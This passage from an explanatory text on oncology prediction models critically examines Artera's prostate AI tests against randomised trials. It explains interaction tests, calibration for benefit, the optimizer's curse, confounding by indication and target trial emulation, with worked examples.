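A new trial of a predictive model can take a decade to produce results, but researchers can get an answer sooner from a finished randomised trial if somebody kept the patients' biopsies. For Anna's decision, they would need samples from both arms of BREAKWATER. With samples only from patients who took the encorafenib combination, they could test only whether the model was prognostic.

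The procedure has four steps:

1. Lock the model, threshold, main outcome and analysis plan, as for any final test, before anyone links scores to the trial's outcomes.
2. Score every patient with a usable sample, in both arms, without access to treatment or outcome. Report how many patients had no sample and whether they differed from the rest.
3. Fit a survival model with a treatment-by-score term.
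4. Report absolute effects, meaning the share of patients with the event by a fixed date in each arm and each score group, with confidence intervals.

For a test with a positive or negative result, the model in step 3 is

hazard = h₀(t) × exp(β₁T + β₂M + β₃TM)

T is 1 for patients who got the treatment and 0 for the others, M is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, and h₀(t) is the hazard of an untreated, test-negative patient at time t. The treatment's hazard ratio is exp(β₁) in test-negative patients and exp(β₁ + β₃) in test-positive ones. In untreated patients, exp(β₂) measures how prognostic the test is. If the test is purely prognostic, β₃ is zero even when β₂ is large, so the *interaction test* checks whether β₃ differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

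The trial arms can be compared fairly within each score group because the score uses only information from before treatment, so it cannot disturb the randomisation. But the patients were recruited for another purpose, perhaps under older standards of care. Some newer trials, such as BALANCE in prostate cancer, measure the biomarker before randomising.

### The Artera prostate tests

Artera, a US company, has helped test its prostate cancer models on three different treatment questions, with stored biopsies from randomised trials. The models use biopsy slides and variables such as age and blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA).

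| | RTOG 9408 | RTOG 9202 | STAMPEDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment added to radiotherapy | 4 months of hormone therapy or none | 28 months of hormone therapy or 4 | Long-term hormone therapy with or without abiraterone |
| Men analysed | 1,594 | 1,192 | 1,137 |
| Main outcome | Distant metastasis | Distant metastasis | Metastasis or death |
| HR, higher-benefit group (95% interval) | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) | 0.55 (0.41–0.73) | 0.47 (0.31–0.70) |
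| HR, lower-benefit group (95% interval) | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) | 1.06 (0.61–1.84) | 0.83 (0.63–1.09) |
| Interaction P | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Absolute benefit, higher v lower group | 10.5 v 0.5 points at 15 years | 14 v 0 points at 15 years | 19 v 2 points at 5 years |

The ratios for the two RTOG trials are *subdistribution* hazard ratios, which account for men who die of something else before their cancer spreads.

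Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built their test for short-term hormone therapy mainly on two trials. Every man had hormone therapy in one trial, and none did in the other. A model trained this way can reflect differences between the trials rather than effects of the treatment. A separate trial, RTOG 9408, is a good check on this because it randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

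The team set the threshold at the 67th percentile of the development scores, partly because this gave the largest difference in treatment effect in the tuning data. They then locked the model. In RTOG 9408, 34% of the men tested positive. Among them, hormone therapy cut the 15-year risk of distant metastasis from 14.4% to 4.0%. Among the men who tested negative, the risk was 7.4% without hormone therapy and 6.9% with it.

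The result held for deaths in men whose cancer had spread, but Spratt and colleagues found no significant interaction for metastasis-free survival (P = 0.31) or overall survival (P = 0.23). They attribute this to the 78% of deaths in the trial that were not from prostate cancer, which no biopsy slide could predict. That is a fair reason to choose metastasis as the main outcome, but the trial has not shown that the test identifies men who would live longer with hormone therapy.

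The test-negative men deserve the closest look because they would go without hormone therapy. Urology Times' *The ArteraAI Prostate Test* notes that the test's economic advantage depends entirely on identifying these men correctly. Their estimated reduction in metastasis from hormone therapy was half a percentage point, with an interval from −2.8 to 3.7, so the therapy might still prevent metastasis in nearly 4 of every 100 of them.

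The paper says that "independent biostatisticians" ran the validation, but it lists both of them as affiliated with Artera. They were presumably independent of the people who built the model, but not of the company that sells it. The team had also tested an earlier model on the same trial. *An AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker*, presented by Spratt, Sun and colleagues at a conference in 2022, reported hazard ratios of 0.33 and 1.00 for that model, with an interaction P of 0.0021. The team therefore already knew that this kind of model did well on this trial, though the later model's slightly weaker result suggests that they did not keep trying models until the numbers improved.

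Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, trained a separate model on six trials to predict who benefits from 28 months of hormone therapy instead of four, and tested it on a seventh, RTOG 9202. The model was prognostic as well as predictive, since men who tested positive had 2.35 times the rate of metastasis of those who tested negative, regardless of treatment.

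The evidence is too weak to show that about a third of men with high-risk cancer could safely skip the extra 24 months, as Armstrong and colleagues conclude. The hazard ratio of 1.06 for the 407 test-negative men has an interval from 0.61 to 1.84, so longer treatment could cut their rate of metastasis by up to 39% or raise it by up to 84%. The interaction P value of 0.04 is only just below the usual threshold. The developers held RTOG 9202 out from the new model, but the trial was not new to them because the 2022 model had trained on its outcomes.

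*Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy* (Parker, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the newest analysis, tests whether a model predicts benefit from abiraterone. It covers two STAMPEDE trials in men whose cancer had not spread beyond the nearby lymph nodes but was at very high risk of doing so. Unlike the RTOG models, this model had already been validated as a prognostic test. In the 268 men with the highest scores, abiraterone raised five-year metastasis-free survival from 62% to 81%. In the other 869, survival rose from 82% to 84%.

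Parker and colleagues call the study post hoc, meaning they planned it after the trials had been designed and run. OncoDaily's *STAMPEDE Updates* (2026) adds that they specified the hypothesis and the analysis before looking at outcomes. Doing so is better than an unplanned search, but the origin of the threshold also matters. The 2026 abstract describes the threshold, the top quarter of scores, as previously established.

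A year earlier, Nicholas James, who leads STAMPEDE, had presented a similar analysis of the same trials. The usual prognostic cut-offs put 89% of the men in the high-risk group, so they were no help. According to UroToday's *ASCO 2025* (2025), the researchers found the top-quarter cut-off through an exploratory search of the trial's own data to maximize the difference in benefit, which James named as a limitation. James gave a slightly different account in UroToday's *AI Model Identifies STAMPEDE Patients Needing Treatment Intensification* (2025), saying they tried splitting the men at the median and into quartiles, and kept the split that best separated good outcomes from bad.

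If the researchers chose the cut-off for its prognostic value alone, the interaction test would be less distorted. If they chose it to maximise the difference in benefit, and the 2026 paper reused it, the P value of 0.02 is too low. Part of the difference could then be due to chance, as when a developer keeps the best of many models, and retesting on largely the same men would not remove that part. Only a different trial would settle this, and James said that few comparable ones exist.

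The two trials also differ in which outcomes showed the pattern. In RTOG 9408, the interaction appeared for distant metastasis but not for metastasis-free or overall survival. For STAMPEDE, OncoDaily reports a similar pattern for overall survival and prostate cancer deaths, but not for time to distant metastasis. The models, drugs and patients differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But if the score picks out tumours that respond to hormone treatment, one would expect the difference to show up in metastasis.

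Some results support the claim that the model predicts benefit from abiraterone. According to OncoDaily, ordinary clinical risk factors showed no significant interaction with abiraterone, and the difference between score groups appeared in men with and without cancer in the lymph nodes.

Artera developed the test and helped to fund the STAMPEDE research, according to the Institute of Cancer Research. The 2025 analysis had four authors who worked for Artera and held its stock, according to disclosures published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). Company involvement is normal at this stage because the company has the software, but Artera staff took part in both the RTOG 9408 and STAMPEDE analyses, and each of the three treatment claims rests on a single set of trial data. A hospital should give considerable weight to a repeat analysis by a group with no stake in the result.

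### Recomputing the interaction

Readers can check a published interaction test with a calculator, as long as the paper gives the hazard ratio and 95% interval for each group. The calculation uses natural logarithms because the uncertainty in a hazard ratio is roughly symmetrical on that scale. For STAMPEDE:

1. Take the difference in log hazard ratios: ln 0.47 − ln 0.83 = −0.755 + 0.186 = −0.57.
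2. Find each standard error by dividing the width of the interval, in logs, by 3.92 (twice 1.96). This gives (ln 0.70 − ln 0.31) / 3.92 = 0.21 for the high scorers and (ln 1.09 − ln 0.63) / 3.92 = 0.14 for the others.
3. Combine them: √(0.21² + 0.14²) = 0.25.
4. Divide the difference by its standard error: z = −0.57 / 0.25 = −2.3, which corresponds to a P value of about 0.02.

This agrees with the published figure. The same calculation gives about 0.009 for RTOG 9408 and 0.04 for RTOG 9202, also in line with the papers. This check can reveal an arithmetic mistake or a missing interaction test, but not a threshold chosen after seeing the outcomes.

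Converted to a ratio, the difference means that the hazard ratio in the high scorers is 0.57 (e^−0.57) times that in the other men, with an interval from about 0.35 to 0.93. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a very large difference in relative benefit to a slight one.

A purely prognostic score would have produced about half of the 19-point gain in the high scorers, because their risk was higher. Averaging the two hazard ratios, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.70. The earlier example used this ratio and the STAMPEDE survival rates without abiraterone, which were 62% for high scorers and 82% for low scorers. With equal relative benefit, the gains would have been about 10 points for high scorers and 5 for low scorers. The observed gains were 19 and 2.

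### When one subgroup is significant and the other is not

Whether a benefit is statistically significant depends on the number of events as well as the size of the effect. A significant benefit in one group but not in the other therefore doesn't show that the treatment works only in the first, yet people often draw that conclusion without doing an interaction test.

Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.70 in both test-positive and test-negative patients. With equal arms, the standard error of a log hazard ratio is roughly 2 / √events. If the positive group has 400 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.85, which is clearly significant. If the negative group has 60 events, the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.16, which is not significant. A careless analyst would conclude that only test-positive patients gain from the drug, even though the hazard ratio is the same in both groups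 and the test does not predict benefit.

*A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model to Guide Use of Whole-Pelvic Radiation Therapy* (Sayan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example from another trial, RTOG 9413. The researchers used an Artera prognostic model to sort 81 men and compared whole-pelvis radiotherapy with prostate-only radiotherapy. The outcome they measured was a rise in PSA that signals returning cancer.

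| Group | HR (95% interval) | Significant alone? |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.35 (0.14–0.86) | Yes |
| Low or intermediate risk | 0.66 (0.29–1.48) | No |

The P value for the interaction was 0.30. The difference in log hazard ratios is −0.63, larger than in STAMPEDE, but its standard error is 0.62 because there were so few men. Sayan and colleagues rightly call the finding exploratory and estimate that a proper test would need about 500 patients.

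A non-significant interaction doesn't prove that the benefit is equal. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (2026) notes that because interaction tests have low power, researchers sometimes count P values below 0.10 as significant, though they should agree on this threshold in advance.

The early publicity for the STAMPEDE result shows how easily prognosis and prediction of benefit get confused. The Institute of Cancer Research reported that abiraterone cut the five-year risk of death from 17% to 9% in test-positive men and from 7% to 4% in test-negative men. It called the second difference neither statistically nor clinically significant and said these men could avoid the drug. But the relative reductions are similar, at 47% and 43%. On these figures, the test looks prognostic, and test-negative men gain less in absolute terms because their starting risk is lower. The figures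 don't disprove the predictive claim, because they are rounded and UroToday reports a significant interaction for prostate cancer deaths in the same analysis. Still, some patients would accept side effects for three fewer deaths per 100 men.

### Calibration for benefit

A model that gives only a positive or negative result can be tested with just the interaction test and the absolute effects. Some models also estimate how much each patient will benefit, such as a 12-percentage-point higher chance of being free of relapse at five years. *Calibration for benefit* is how closely these estimates match the average benefit patients get.

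Because nobody can observe one patient's benefit, testers divide the trial's patients into four or five groups by predicted benefit and compare outcomes between the two arms within each group. The invented trial below has 800 patients in four groups, each with 100 patients from each arm.

| Group | Predicted benefit | Event-free without the drug | Event-free with the drug | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
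| 1 (highest) | 18 points | 62% | 74% | 12 points |
| 2 | 10 points | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| 3 | 2 points | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| 4 (lowest) | −6 points | 88% | 88% | 0 points |

The average predicted and observed benefits are both 6 points, but the predictions are too extreme. A line through the four pairs has a *calibration slope* of 0.5 instead of the ideal 1, because an extra 8 points of predicted benefit goes with only 4 points of observed benefit. The model predicts that the drug will harm group 4, when it made no difference to them.

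Comparing only the averages would not reveal this, because a model that predicted a benefit of 6 points for everyone would also have the correct average but be useless for choosing whom to treat.

The main limit is noise. With 100 patients per arm, the 95% interval for group 1's benefit runs from about −1 to 25 points. For group 4 it runs from −9 to 9, so the trial can't rule out the harm the model predicted. Larger groups give steadier estimates but can hide patients for whom the predictions are badly wrong. In real trials, some patients leave before five years, so testers have to estimate the event-free share with survival curves.

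Efthimiou and colleagues tried this outside oncology, on 1,776 older patients from a trial of medication reviews. They built two models to predict the reviews' effect on survival. One had a slope of 0.45, so its predictions were probably too extreme, though the interval ran from −0.43 to 1.34. The other, a random forest, had a slope of 2.77, so its predictions varied too little between patients.

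### C-for-benefit

The *C-for-benefit* measures whether a model ranks patients correctly by benefit. In the usual version, a tester calculates it as follows:

1. Match each treated patient with an untreated one who has similar characteristics or a similar predicted benefit.
2. Give the pair an observed benefit of +1 if the treated patient went longer without the event, −1 if the untreated one did, and 0 if the follow-up is too short to tell.
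3. Compare pairs that have different observed benefits. The C-for-benefit is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the higher observed benefit also had the higher predicted benefit.

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the model predicted a benefit of 18 points for one pair and 2 for another. The comparison counts as correct if the treated patient did better in the first pair and worse in the second.

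Even a good model can score low on this measure. In a simulated trial of 2,000 patients, Efthimiou and colleagues used a model with the correct mathematical form, and it scored only 0.53 (interval 0.50 to 0.56) on patients held out from training. Two matched patients can differ in survival for many reasons unrelated to the drug, and the measure counts a difference of one day the same as a difference of ten years.

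Different ways of matching also give different values, and under some conditions even the correct model can score below 0.5. The measure does not reflect the size of the predictions. The two models of medication reviews scored 0.55 and 0.53, although their calibration slopes were 0.45 and 2.77. Efthimiou and colleagues advise using the measure with caution and always alongside calibration for benefit.

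### The Qini curve

The *Qini curve* comes from marketing, where companies use it to decide which customers to send an offer. In medicine, it shows how much a population would gain if doctors treated only the patients with the highest predicted benefit. The tester ranks all patients by predicted benefit, then plots the total gain from treating the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. A straight line from zero to the final point shows the expected gain from treating the same number of patients chosen at random.

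For the invented trial, the gains per 100 people in the whole population are:

| Share treated | Gain if chosen by the model | Gain if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Top 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Top 75% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The 3.0 is a quarter of group 1's 12 points, because group 1 is a quarter of the population. The *Qini coefficient* is the area between the curve and the straight line, here 1.25 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. The curve suggests that doctors could leave a quarter of patients untreated without losing any benefit, although the wide interval for group 4 makes this uncertain.

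Like the C-for-benefit, the Qini curve uses only the ranking, so it would look the same if every prediction were twice as large. The Qini coefficient depends on how well the treatment works overall and on how the tester scales the axes, so values from different trials are hard to compare. A tester who uses the curve to choose the best threshold also needs to confirm it on other patients, for the same reason that the STAMPEDE cut-off needs another trial.

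A model with a good curve may still not improve treatment. In the same simulation, Efthimiou and colleagues compared two-year survival if doctors followed the model with survival if they treated everyone. The difference was 0 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 3. Among patients the model predicted the treatment would harm, survival was 2 points lower with treatment, but the interval ran from −13 to 9. A sample of 2,000 patients was therefore too small to show that the model could identify people who should avoid treatment.

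A model's curve can lie above the straight line even if the model is not predictive in the relative sense. If the drug had a hazard ratio of 0.70 in all four groups of the invented trial, there would be no interaction in the hazard ratio, but the gains would still differ, at about 10, 7, 6 and 3 points. Treating the top quarter would yield 2.4 per 100 people, against 1.6 for a random quarter. Testers should therefore plot a second curve for a simple comparison model, which estimates each patient's risk without the drug and applies the trial's average hazard ratio to it. If the new model's curve is no higher than this second curve, its ranking adds nothing to an ordinary prognostic score.

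## Comparing predicted with realised efficacy

A model that did well in a finished trial can still overestimate how much patients will benefit. *Realised efficacy* is the benefit patients get when doctors act on the model's recommendations. A hospital needs careful records to compare this benefit with the prediction, and a fair comparison group to explain any difference.

### Saving the prediction and counting everyone

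A hospital should save each recommendation on the day the model produces it, in a file nobody can edit. The entry should include the model version, the ranked drugs, and the predicted chance of a defined outcome on each drug by a set date, such as response by week 16. Staff later record which treatment the patient started, when and at what dose, or why the patient never started treatment. If the hospital reconstructs the predictions afterwards, it may use a newer version of the model or records that reveal the outcome.

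Suppose a model advises on 100 patients and predicts, on average, a 40% chance of response to the recommended drug.

| What happened | Patients | Responded to the recommended drug |
|---|---|---|
| Started the recommended drug | 70 | 21 |
| Started a different treatment | 18 | – |
| Died or became too ill to start | 12 | – |

Of the 70 patients who started the recommended drug, 30% responded. Testers should compare this with the average prediction for the same 70, which may be higher than 40% because the sickest patients probably never started. Of all 100 patients, 21% responded to the recommended drug. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system needs this lower figure too, because it can't know in advance which patients will die before treatment starts.

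Neither percentage is a benefit, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared on another treatment.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

Suppose a program ranks five drugs for Anna, each of which would give her a 20% chance of response. The program's predictions have random errors that average zero for each drug, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. It recommends the drug with the highest prediction, which is usually one it has overestimated. The highest of the five predictions averages about 29%, but Anna's chance of responding to the recommended drug is still 20%.

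*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Its table (reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*) gives an average overestimate of 0.56 standard deviations with two equally good options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, those overestimates are 4.5, 9.3 and 12.3 points. A program that considers more drugs can therefore predict higher efficacy for the one it recommends, even if that drug works no better.

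The proof is short. Let p be a drug's predicted response rate and t its true rate. Call the chosen drug c and the truly best drug b. The program chose c, so p_c is at least p_b. Drug b is the best, so t_b is at least t_c. Therefore

p_c − t_c ≥ p_b − t_b

The right-hand side averages zero because the predictions are unbiased. The left-hand side, the patient's disappointment, must average zero or more.

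The overestimate is smaller when the drugs differ in how well they work, because the program then picks the best one more often. It is also smaller when the program makes similar errors for all the drugs. If it overrates every drug by the same amount for a particular patient, choosing between them adds no further error.

Suppose the drugs' true response rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the program's prediction errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 8 points. The predictions have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. On average, the highest of five predictions is 31.6%, but the true response rate of that drug is 24.2%. Following the program is still better than picking a drug at random (20%), but its forecast is more than 7 points too high.

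*Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that some researchers compare the top estimate with the true efficacy of the best option instead of the chosen one. The truly best of these five drugs averages about 27%, so the error by that definition is under 5 points. For a patient who takes the chosen drug, the relevant gap is the larger one between the top estimate and that drug's true efficacy.

### Shrinking predictions towards the mean

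Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with what was known beforehand. If true rates and errors both follow a normal distribution, the corrected prediction is

m + w(p − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true response rate, τ is the standard deviation of the true rates and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the last example, w is 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36, so a prediction of 31.6% becomes 20 + 0.36 × 11.6 = 24.2%, which is the drug's true response rate on average. If all the drugs are equally good, τ and w are zero, and every prediction shrinks to 20%.

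Shrinkage can also change which drug ranks first. With the same spread of true rates, suppose the program predicts 35% for a rarely used drug, with an error of 12 points, and 30% for a common one, with an error of 6. The weights are 0.2 and 0.5, so the corrected predictions are 23% and 25%. The common drug now ranks higher because its prediction rests on better evidence.

As Ben-Haim points out, the distribution of the true rates is hard to know. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that the results are sensitive to the distribution chosen, and they set part of the shrinkage separately for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. A tester can also estimate w from held-out patients, as the calibration slope for response instead of benefit. This works only if the patients' health did not influence which drug they got.

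### Scoring a model with its own forecasts

Developers sometimes estimate the value of a recommendation system by using a model to predict what would have happened if everyone had followed the recommendations. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this approach in 53 of 55 relevant papers in one management journal, 16 of them about healthcare. They then simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, with no assignment able to improve employment, and the same approach estimated gains of around 60%.

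High accuracy doesn't prevent this. In one of their examples, adapted to a drug, the benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 points at 99% of the maximum dose, and drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to these data is off by at most 1.5 points for every dose up to the peak. But the line keeps rising, so a program that relies on it recommends the maximum dose, predicting 99.5 points of benefit when the patient gets none. Fitting a second line to new patients would not expose the error, because that line would also be wrong at the maximum dose.

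Such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but a real model covers many combinations of patient and treatment, and its recommendations will favour those it overrates. The simulation doesn't prove that the gains reported for real refugee programs were false. Bastani and colleagues note that one of the teams they criticised later showed gains without relying on a model's forecasts.

A safer method uses real outcomes from a randomised trial whose patients the developers held out:

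1. Run the locked model on every patient and note which trial drug it recommends.
2. Keep the patients who, by chance, received that drug.
3. Weight each of them by 1 divided by their chance of receiving it.
4. Compare their weighted average outcome with the model's forecast.

Suppose a trial randomly assigned 400 patients to drug A or drug B with equal probability. The model recommends A for 240 of them and B for 160. About half of each group received the recommended drug, for a total of 200 patients. If 50 of these responded, the realised response rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 31%, so a forecast of 33% would be too high.

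This method gives noisy estimates when there are many drugs. In a trial with ten equal arms, only a tenth of the patients would have received the model's choice. Testers can reduce the noise by starting from a model's forecasts and correcting them with the observed outcomes. The estimate stays unbiased even if the forecasts are poor.

Digital twins and *synthetic control arms* are attempts to do without randomised comparison patients. A digital twin simulates a patient's missing outcome, while a synthetic control arm replaces a trial's comparison group with simulated outcomes or records of earlier patients. Simulated outcomes can repeat the errors that led the model to recommend the treatment. Earlier patients may have been sicker, had fewer scans, or lacked access to newer drugs if the cancer returned. Villa and colleagues consider both methods less mature than AI tools that help run trials,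 such as those that find eligible patients, and say the methodological and regulatory problems remain unresolved.

### When sicker patients get one of the drugs

Without a trial, testers may use hospital records to compare drugs. Doctors' reasons for choosing a drug, such as a patient's frailty, distort these comparisons. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. In the invented example below, doctors mostly give drug A to frail patients.

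| Patients | Alive at one year on drug A | Alive at one year on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 32 of 40 (80%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| Frail | 64 of 160 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 96 of 200 (48%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |

Drug A is 10 points better for both fit and frail patients, yet it looks 14 points worse overall. A hospital that compared only the totals would conclude that a model recommending drug A was harming patients.

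*Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. A fit patient had a 20% chance of getting drug A, so each of the 40 who got it counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 patients. A frail patient had an 80% chance, so each one on drug A counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 patients. Weighted survival on drug A is (32 × 5 + 64 × 1.25) / 400 = 60%. The same calculation gives 50% for drug B, which recovers the true difference of 10 percentage points.

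The correction fails if nobody recorded frailty. Every patient then appears to have had a 50% chance of receiving each drug, so all the weights are equal and the result is still 48% against 62%. Adding more patients narrows the confidence interval around this wrong result.

Weighting also fails for treatments that a group never received. If no frail patient got drug B, their chance of getting it was zero and there is no outcome to weight. If one of the 200 did, that patient would count as 200 people and determine the result for half the population. This matters for AI recommendations because records contain the least evidence about unusual ones. *How life-cycle real-world evidence can bridge evidentiary gaps in precision oncology* notes that small genetic groups cause similar trouble for methods that match each treated patient with an untreated one.

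*Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (Orcutt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used partly simulated data to test hazard ratio estimates when records omit a relevant factor or some groups have no chance of receiving a treatment. When neither problem was present, the bias was typically below 4%, and the 95% intervals contained the true hazard ratio 94% to 96% of the time. Either problem increased the bias, and larger samples then made the intervals miss the true value more often.

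### Emulating a target trial

Weighting cannot fix a badly designed comparison. In *target trial emulation*, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then copy it as closely as the records allow. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* lists the parts to specify. For Anna's treatment, they might look like this:

| Part | Ideal trial | Hospital records |
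|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Untreated metastatic colorectal cancer with BRAF V600E | The same, using only facts known at the start |
| Treatments | Encorafenib, cetuximab and FOLFOX, or standard chemotherapy, begun within four weeks | The first regimen in the pharmacy records |
| Assignment | By chance | By doctors, with weighting for known differences |
| Start of follow-up | Randomisation | The tumour board meeting |
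| Outcome | Overall survival | Date of death from a national register |
| Comparison | Everyone assigned to each treatment | Everyone who could have followed each plan |

Researchers can easily start follow-up at the wrong point. Suppose 100 patients are waiting for a useless drug that takes two months to arrive, and 20 die before it does. If researchers count survival from the biopsy and call those 20 "untreated", the untreated group gets all the early deaths and the drug seems to prolong life. This is called *immortal time bias* because patients counted as treated must have survived the wait. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* lists waits for genomic tests and for matched drugs as typical causes.

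Counting survival time only from the genomic test may not be enough to avoid bias. Doctors may order the test because a cancer is getting worse, so its timing can indicate prognosis. *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing* found that the timing was associated with the risk of death.

In the table, patients have four weeks to start treatment, so nobody belongs to either group on the first day. Researchers can put a copy of each patient in both groups and drop a copy when the patient's treatment departs from that group's plan. They then reweight the remaining copies to make up for those dropped. A patient who dies in the second week before starting either drug counts as a death in both groups.

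Emulations have a mixed record in oncology. *Target trial emulation in oncology* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 emulations of cancer treatments and judged that 30 were open to immortal time bias. It compared 21 emulated results with real trials, and only nine agreed on both the size of the effect and whether it was statistically clear. Researchers could apply only 228 of 568 trial eligibility criteria in their emulations, often because the records lacked the information.

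Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation studies in oncology*, found agreement on both counts in six of 10 comparisons, but their definition of agreement is generous. In one of the six, the trial's hazard ratio was 0.61 (interval 0.33 to 1.11), while the emulation's was 1.44 before adjustment and 1.11 after. This counts as agreement because neither the trial's result nor the adjusted one was statistically significant, and 1.11 is at the edge of the trial's interval. Yet a doctor would lean towards the treatment after reading only the trial and against it after reading only the emulation.

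Huang and colleagues recommend reproducing a known trial result before studying a new question. For Anna's cancer, researchers could check whether their emulation gives a survival hazard ratio near BREAKWATER's 0.49. They should also register the protocol first. Only four of the 54 studies in Huang's review and one of the 54 in Tan's had done so.

### Trial patients and ordinary patients

Even an unbiased trial result may be too optimistic for a hospital's patients, because trials tend to recruit fitter people. Orcutt and colleagues built a framework called TrialTranslator to measure this, using records of about 153,000 people with advanced lung, breast, prostate or colorectal cancer from around 280 US clinics. For each cancer, they trained a model to predict death using information such as age, weight loss and blood tests. They then emulated 11 major trials, sorted the eligible patients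 into three risk groups of equal size, and weighted the treatment groups within each.

The table shows median overall survival in months for two of the trials, with the newer or better treatment first. KEYNOTE-189 tested adding the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy for lung cancer. FIRE-3 compared cetuximab with bevacizumab, each given with FOLFIRI, for colorectal cancer.

| Patients | KEYNOTE-189 | FIRE-3 |
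|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 22.0 v 10.6 | 33.1 v 25.6 |
| Emulation, low risk | 23.9 v 19.8 | 53.0 v 45.7 |
| Emulation, medium risk | 12.4 v 11.0 | 31.4 v 27.4 |
| Emulation, high risk | 5.1 v 4.7 | 12.9 v 12.8 |

Across the trials, the median survival gain was smaller than the published gain by 2.3 months in low-risk patients, 4.2 months in medium-risk patients and 5.7 months in high-risk patients. The figures for four of the 11 trials are for progression-free survival instead. In the high-risk groups, median survival on treatment averaged 62% below the trial figures.

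Shorter survival only partly explains why high-risk patients gained fewer months. In KEYNOTE-189, pembrolizumab roughly doubled median survival. The same effect in the high-risk patients would have raised their median from 4.7 months to more than 9, but it reached only 5.1.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the method. Among patients who met the trials' strict entry criteria, the benefit, measured by hazard ratios, was still about 35% weaker on average than in the trials. More than half of the patients with each cancer had no performance status (a standard score of how well a patient copes with daily life) recorded at diagnosis of advanced disease. Many patients on the control treatment may also have received the newer drug later. In the KEYNOTE-189 emulation, low-risk patients on chemotherapy lived almost twice as long as the trial's control group, so the small gain from pembrolizumab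 in low-risk patients doesn't show that the drug works poorly in fit people.

Reduced doses could also explain the weaker effect in high-risk patients. On average, only 61% of patients received a standard first dose, but this share differed by less than 5% between risk groups. When the analysis was restricted to standard doses, the difference in median survival stayed within three months of the original estimate in 15 of 18 comparisons. Orcutt and colleagues conclude that low starting doses are unlikely to be the cause. However, three months is a wide margin when the gaps are two to six months, and later dose cuts or skipped cycles could still matter.

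A model whose estimates of treatment effects come from trials could overestimate efficacy most for the frailest patients. A hospital can check for this by comparing predicted and realised outcomes separately for patients at low, medium and high risk.

### From a matched drug to a response

Many treatment recommendations start with a genetic test that matches a mutation to a drug. In *Broad versus limited gene panels to guide treatment*, Trédan, Pouessel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a panel covering more genes would help. Their French trial, ProfiLER-02, enrolled patients with advanced cancers and no routine marker for a standard targeted drug. Researchers ran two panels on each tumour, one covering 324 genes and the other 87. After the cancer had progressed, the molecular tumour board saw the two reports in random order.

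The larger panel found a matched drug for 51.6% of the 339 patients and the smaller one for 36.9%. Fewer patients started a drug that the panel had identified, 14.2% with the larger panel and 8.8% with the smaller. The larger panel did not significantly improve outcomes. Among the 43 patients who started a matched drug after the first review, median progression-free survival was 1.9 months with one panel and 2.6 with the other, but the paper's text and graph assign these medians to opposite panels. The hazard ratio was 0.76, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.40, so the trial was far too small to rule out a difference. The board also opened the second report if the first offered no match, which would make the groups' outcomes more alike.

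MEGALiT, a Swedish study, gave matched drugs to patients whose cancer had progressed after standard treatment. *Feasibility and outcome of genomics-guided treatment selection in advanced cancer* (Ny, Fagman and colleagues, 2025) reports on four drugs and 153 enrolments, including five people who enrolled twice.

| | ProfiLER-02 | MEGALiT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 339 | 153 |
| Had a matched drug | 192 | 44 |
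| Started one | 51 | 38 |
| Tumour responded | 5 | 2 |
| Responders among those who started | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Responders among those with a match | 2.6% | 4.5% |

Ny and colleagues give the response rate as 6%, or two of the 32 patients whose response they could evaluate. All these figures are low, but ProfiLER-02's falls far more when the denominator includes everyone with a match. Fifty-eight of its patients died between randomisation and the board's review, which came a median of 7.6 months later. Most of that wait was by design, because the board met only after the cancer had progressed. Among patients with a match, death before the review was the most common reason for not starting the drug, followed by deterioration or death in the two months after it.

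In MEGALiT, patients typically waited 28 days from enrolment to the board and another 26 days for the first dose. Six of the 44 patients with a match became too ill to start. Blood tests for tumour DNA shortened the wait for the board to 21 days, compared with 35 for a biopsy, but 22% of the blood tests were inconclusive.

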